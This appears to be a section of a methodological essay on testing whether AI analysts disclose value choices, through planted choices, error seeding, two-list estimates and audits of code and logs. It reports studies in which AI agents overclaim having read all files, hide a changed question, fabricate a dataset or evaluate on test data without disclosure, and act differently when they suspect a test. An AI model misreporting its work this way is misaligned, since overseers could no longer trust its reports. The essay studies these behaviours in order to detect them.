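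The same filter would be wrong for value presuppositions. Few ordinary readers would have objected to measuring patients' need by the cost of their care, so the filter would have removed the flag that mattered most to sick patients with low bills. A filter should select flags by their effect on the decision, and also keep any objection from the people the finding describes.

Any of these remedies can remove a flag that somebody needs, so the published file should list each choice the analyst left out of the report and why. An entry such as "60% of the median: omitted because the limit of three flags was reached" would take one line and let anyone who opened the file see if a choice had been wrongly left out.

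## Testing whether the flags are complete

A published file of omitted choices can list only choices the analyst recognised. Readers can tell when a flag is vague or trivial, but not when one is missing, and a long list of caveats may reassure them that nothing is missing.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to measure how accurate some predictions were but instead ranked the obstacles facing small and medium-sized firms. A lack of skills ranked first because the agent had given it the largest weight. The agent's report listed five limitations but mentioned neither the effect of this weighting nor the change of question.

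The evaluators caught the omission because they knew what the agent should have measured. To measure how often an AI analyst omits a flag, testers likewise need analyses containing a value choice they already know about. They can create these by planting a choice themselves. Software engineers did something similar in the 1970s, when they added known bugs to a program to see what share their testers would find.

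### A planted-choice test step by step

A test of whether an AI analyst flags its poverty line could go like this:

1. The testers take a finished analysis of the five households that measures poverty against 60% of the median.
2. They replace that line in the code with a fixed line of 10. They record the change in a private registry, along with the value judgement, the rival definition and the effect on the result.
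3. They run both versions. Poverty rises in the original and falls in the altered version, so the plant passes the decision test. They would discard one that didn't.
4. They make a control version in which the choice of line makes no difference.
5. They give the analyst one version at a time and ask for a report, without mentioning plants.
6. They compare the flags in each report with the registry and calculate recall and precision.

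An AI agent can do much of the third step, as Liu and colleagues showed with the cancer papers.

To make the control version, testers can change the data so that the rival poverty lines give the same result, since they can't remove the line as they would remove a bug from software. If the five households had incomes of 11, 13, 14, 21 and 42 after the programme, poverty would fall to zero by either line. An analyst that flags the line equally often in both versions is probably reacting to the word "poverty" rather than to the line's effect on the result, so high recall would be weak evidence of its ability to find value presuppositions.

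Testers also shouldn't tell the analyst how many plants to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that when researchers told models how many errors a text contained, GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20. The scorer therefore has to match each flag to a particular plant. A flag that only compares two fixed lines shouldn't earn credit.

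Suppose the testers plant one choice in each of 20 analyses and the analyst flags 14 of them, so its recall on the planted choices is 70%. It also flags 21 choices that nobody planted, and people have to judge whether these are real and relevant. Precision is 100% if all 21 are, but 83% (29 of 35) if only 15 are.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, with at most four in any copy to keep the papers fairly realistic, and included a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The share of errors one model finds is therefore a poor guide to the share another will find, and developers would have to repeat the test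 whenever they changed the model behind an AI analyst.

### OverclaimBench and its registry

A plant is useful only if the material given to the analyst contains enough evidence to find it. OverclaimBench, a test of whether AI agents report their own work accurately, has a good procedure for checking this. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files and write a short brief on each. They planted between one and four defects in every collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off, and recorded every file and line needed to identify each defect. Before running the agents, they checked three things:

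- A model that saw only the relevant files reported the defect.
- It did not report the defect once they had repaired it.
- If the evidence was spread over several files, it did not report the defect when any of them was missing.

Testers could check planted value choices in the same way. Suppose code ranks patients by a column called "need", and a separate data dictionary shows that the column contains past costs. A model given both files should be able to identify the value choice. If it can do so from the code alone, some other clue reveals the planted choice.

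But the first check would exclude any value choice that models don't recognise even when shown the evidence, and those are the ones an AI analyst is most likely to leave out. Testers should keep such a plant if people can explain why it matters, and report recall on these plants separately.

#### What the agents claimed to have read

Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models on five tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it, yet the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The agent claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of them and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. The prompts asked agents to report how they scoped their review and did not encourage cheating.

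The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. Agents read more files when they had to delegate to subagents, but their incomplete reviews were misleading more often (93.8% compared with 80.7%).

These rates may not hold for ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The tasks also had nothing to do with value judgements. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept an AI analyst's assurance that it has flagged every value choice. Agents made false claims about which files they had opened, even though anyone with the logs could check those claims, and a claim to have considered every definition is much harder to check.

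Even when agents had seen all the evidence for a defect, they reported it only 83.2% of the time. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, it sometimes restated the flawed step correctly, without noting the change, and then approved the proof. They suggest that the model may have matched the proof to a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. An AI analyst could similarly describe an unusual definition as the standard one, and testers who looked only at the report might give its flag full marks.

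### Deleting assumptions from a report

Planted choices test the analyst, so a developer who also uses a second model to look for missing flags needs a separate test for that auditor. The simplest is to delete one flag from a report with good flags and check whether the auditor detects the omission.

Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, did something similar with reports from security operations centres, which investigate possible cyberattacks. They damaged good reports in four ways, one of which was to keep the conclusion but remove the assumptions, baselines and criteria behind it and the reasoning that connected it to the evidence. This resembles reporting that "poverty fell" without giving the poverty line.

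They then had two AI reviewers assess the reports using a checklist based partly on interviews with 15 practitioners. One reviewer only applied the checklist, while the other also turned each item into questions specific to the report it was reviewing.

| Reviewer | Clearly identified the defect | Partly identified it | Missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Checklist and specific questions | 29 | 9 | 6 |

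The more thorough reviewer at least partly identified the defect in 10 of the 12 reports whose conclusions had lost their justification. However, all 44 reports in this comparison were damaged, so we can't tell how often either reviewer would have complained about a good one. An experienced analyst who rated the thorough reviewer's comments thought it sometimes overemphasised minor issues.

#### Why missing statements are hard to find

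Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, did include undamaged versions, and their results are much less encouraging. In some notes summarising medical consultations, they deleted a fact that the consultation had established, and in others they added or altered one. They measured how often AI judges rated the damaged note below the undamaged version, where guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of a judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on deletions. Two of these versions showed the same weakness when run on another company's model.

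Their explanation is that a judge can compare an added statement with the consultation, but a deleted one leaves nothing in the note to compare. Asking judges to look for missing facts mostly made them report problems more often. One version flagged 42% of the notes with deletions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. The most sensitive method of this kind detected only 36.9% of the notes with deletions, but it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes, few enough for its flags to be worth reading.

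Both studies therefore support asking specific questions. An auditor of value flags should list every definition in the code and then look for each one in the report, because Fox and colleagues' judges did worst on questions like "Are any value choices missing?" This method would not catch a definition that the auditor fails to list.

Deleting a statement completely is also difficult. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and 44% failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A report might give its poverty line in the methods section, a table heading and a footnote. If testers delete only one of these, the report still states its poverty line, and they would wrongly penalize the auditor for not reporting it missing.

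### Estimating how many choices nobody flagged

With only 20 plants, a recall of 70% is a rough figure. A common way to calculate its margin of error is the Wilson interval, which Smyth and colleagues also use. For a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases, it runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 out of 20, this gives 48% to 85%. The analyst might therefore flag nearly all such choices or miss about half of them.

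Recall on the plants also lets us estimate how many *unplanted* choices the analyst missed. If it flags 14 of 20 plants and finds the other value choices at the same rate, the 21 it flagged are 70% of the total:

21 × 20/14 = 30.

So there should be about 30 unplanted value choices, nine of them unflagged. Using 85% or 48% instead of 70% gives a total of about 25 or 44, so the number missed could easily be anywhere from four to 23. This method is called error seeding.

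#### Two independent checkers

Testers can make a similar estimate without planting anything. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Two checkers can apply the same method to value choices by independently listing the ones they find in the same analysis. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ choices, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

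Suppose one checker finds 24 and the other finds 20, with 16 in common. The second checker found two-thirds of the first one's choices. If that is also the share it finds of all choices, then its 20 are two-thirds of 30. Between them the checkers found 28, so about two are missing from both lists. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used this method to estimate how many infections two databases had missed, gives a version adjusted for small samples:

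(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1.

Here it gives 29.9, so the adjustment hardly matters.

#### A perfect score

An analyst that flags every plant may still miss some choices. If its true miss rate is *q*, the chance that it catches all 300 plants is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so if the analyst catches all 300, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. Catching all of 20 plants would only rule out rates above 14%.

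The 300 plants also need to vary. If testers swap the same two poverty lines in 300 datasets, a perfect score shows only that the analyst nearly always flags that choice. With 100 plants each for poverty, health and well-being, the limit for each subject would be about 3%.

### How the estimates can go wrong

These estimates can be far off even when the arithmetic is right. In each of the following cases, the estimated total would still be 30.

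| Problem | Example | True number of value choices |
|---|---|---|
| Plants are easier to notice than other choices | The analyst flags 70% of the plants but only half of the other choices | 42 |
| Both checkers share blind spots | Neither checker can recognise ten of the choices | 40 |
| The lists contain false items | Each checker lists four items that aren't value choices and that the other doesn't list | 20 |

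#### Plants that stand out

Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors, and nearly every system caught more of the errors as they became more obvious. Measured recall therefore depends on how well testers hide the planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may not resemble naturally occurring ones.

The difference could be larger for value choices. A poverty line that a tester has swapped in may not fit the rest of the code as well as a convention that the model absorbed from its training data. An analyst might also flag a choice it inherited in altered code more readily than one it made itself.

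Testers can avoid both problems by choosing the data and leaving the definition to the analyst. They could give the analyst the incomes of the five households and ask whether poverty fell. The fixed line of 10 and the line at 60% of the median give opposite answers, so the analyst should flag its choice if it uses either one. This works only for choices whose alternatives the testers have thought of.

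#### Checkers that aren't independent

The estimate from two lists assumes that a choice on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But both checkers are likely to find the obvious choices, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in disease records, where one doctor's diagnosis may feed several databases, and recommends using at least three sources.

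For an AI analyst, the three checkers could be models from two companies and a group of people the research affects. Two models trained on similar text might agree closely and produce a low estimate of missing flags even though both overlook the same conventions.

False items have the opposite effect. In ecology, an error in reading an animal's genes can create a "ghost", an individual that doesn't exist and so never turns up again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains how such items inflate the estimate. If one list is complete and correct but only 80% of the other list's items are genuine, the estimate is 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the true number. So the checkers should settle which items are genuine before anyone estimates the total.

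#### Models that recognise the test

Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues found with versions of o3 that a model's honesty can depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. Smyth and colleagues tried to make their tasks look ordinary by using neutral prompts and each company's normal software. They also keep the planted defects private so that future models can't learn them in training, and plan to share them only with vetted researchers.

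If models are more careful when a task looks like a test, their recall will be lower in ordinary use than in the test. Testers could hide planted presuppositions among an analyst's routine jobs, but they would have to make sure that nobody acts on the altered results. Otherwise, a ministry might redesign a programme because of a poverty line that testers had inserted.

#### Disagreement about what counts

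All these calculations require someone to decide which items are value choices, and experts may disagree. When two experienced raters tried Okada and colleagues' checklist, they agreed on whether a report satisfied an item in only a little over 60% of cases. The items were mostly about whether an explanation was adequate. It seems at least as hard to decide whether choosing between a stock and a flow measure of immigration is a value choice.

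The estimates depend on how strict the judge is. If a strict judge accepts only 14 of the 21 unplanted flags, error seeding gives an estimated total of 14 × 20/14 = 20 instead of 30, and the estimated number missed falls from nine to six, even though the analyst has been no more thorough.

Written rules probably help scorers agree. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models grading the importance of facts had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Another pair using a written rubric reached 0.66, although they also graded a different set of facts. A rubric for value choices could have scorers check whether people who agree on all the evidence might still reject the definition. But scorers who agree because the rules are clear can still be wrong, so testers should publish the disputed items and give the estimate under both a strict and a lenient reading.

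### Swapping the definition

A definition-swap test checks whether the flag changes when the definition does. Testers run the same analysis twice, once with the fixed poverty line and once with the relative one. The flag in the fixed-line report should note that poverty rose by the relative line, and the flag in the relative-line report should note that it fell by the fixed line.

If the flag is identical in both reports, it is probably boilerplate. If the analyst flags the relative line but not the fixed one, it is treating the fixed line as neutral. A test with only relative lines would have missed this. Testers don't need to decide which definition is better or list every other value choice in the analysis.

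*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a similar experiment on two AI systems that carry out research. The researchers invented a task with two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many shapes, and the other to sequences with many colours. They added errors to the test data so that the measures would give different results, and varied which measure the prompt listed first.

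| System and order of measures | Reported shapes only | Reported both | Reported neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, shapes first | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory, colours first | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| The AI Scientist v2, shapes first | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| The AI Scientist v2, colours first | 0 | 13 | 7 |

The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately picked the more flattering measure. But with Agent Laboratory, whether readers learned of the rival measure depended on the order of two items in a prompt. Both systems are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Testers should still vary the order as well as the definition, or they could mistake an effect of the order for an effect of the definition.

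A swap test can't show by itself that the flags are complete. An analyst that never flags any poverty line would be perfectly consistent, and testers can swap only the definitions they have thought of.

### Comparing the report with the code and logs

Code is closer to a full list of what the analyst did. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a system that uses language models to extract each decision from an analysis's code and link it to any statement about it in the report. They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the football data and to 19 human analyses.

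Both the AI and human reports left out many of the decisions in the code, but the AI reports were more complete and more accurate. The text of the AI reports was enough to recover about 64% of the decisions, compared with 53% for the human reports. When a report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time for AI and 85% for humans.

Only 7% to 9% of decisions were "silent", meaning that they were in the code but no statement in the report corresponded to them. This seems hard to reconcile with the 64%. The most likely explanation is that reports mention many decisions too vaguely for anyone to reconstruct them. For example, "We adjusted for household size" corresponds to a line of code but doesn't specify how much extra income a second child is assumed to need. A check for silent decisions would pass that sentence, so an auditor should also check whether the statement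 is specific enough to reproduce the choice.

Access to the code and logs makes auditing much more accurate. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* also tested an AI auditor on research projects, half of which contained a methodological fault, such as selective reporting of results. Some faults occurred naturally, and the researchers inserted others.

| What the auditor saw | Correct verdicts | Faults detected | False alarms |
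|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance. The researchers found cases that readers of the papers could not have spotted. In one, Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on part of the test data, and in another it made up a dataset, apparently to save time. It disclosed neither in the final paper.

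Journals that want complete flags should therefore require the code and logs as well as the report. But an auditor with a 30% false-alarm rate shouldn't reject papers on its own, and a list of coded decisions doesn't show which ones involve values. Balaji and colleagues group decisions into forks by comparing many analyses, so a definition that every analysis shares would appear as a fork with only one option. If every analyst measured need by cost, for example, the comparison would show no alternative.

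### Reviewers with opposed values

People who would reject a definition are the most likely to notice it. Miao and colleagues found that reviewers often pass a slanted analysis when they see only the finished version. It therefore makes sense to recruit reviewers who disagree with one another and give them the code or a plain description of it. For a poverty study, one reviewer might favour a fixed poverty line and another a relative one. Each would list the choices she objects to before reading the flags, since the flags might otherwise influence which choices she considers.

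People may also be better than AI judges at noticing omissions, at least relative to how well they notice errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as errors. But they caught only about a quarter to a third of each, so one careful reader isn't enough.

Opposed reviewers can make the estimate from two lists too high, because each may notice mainly what the other overlooks. If they find 24 and 20 choices but share only 12, the formula gives a total of 40, even if the 32 they found between them are all there are. Like-minded reviewers tend to make the estimate too low, so using both kinds of pair would give a rough range, though it would still leave out anything that none of the four reviewers can see.

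Reviewers' objections can also improve the next planted-choice test. When a reviewer finds a value choice that the AI analyst didn't flag, testers can check whether it changes the result and, if so, add it to the registry. Over time, a larger share of the registry would be conventions that AI analysts overlook rather than choices that testers found easy to invent.
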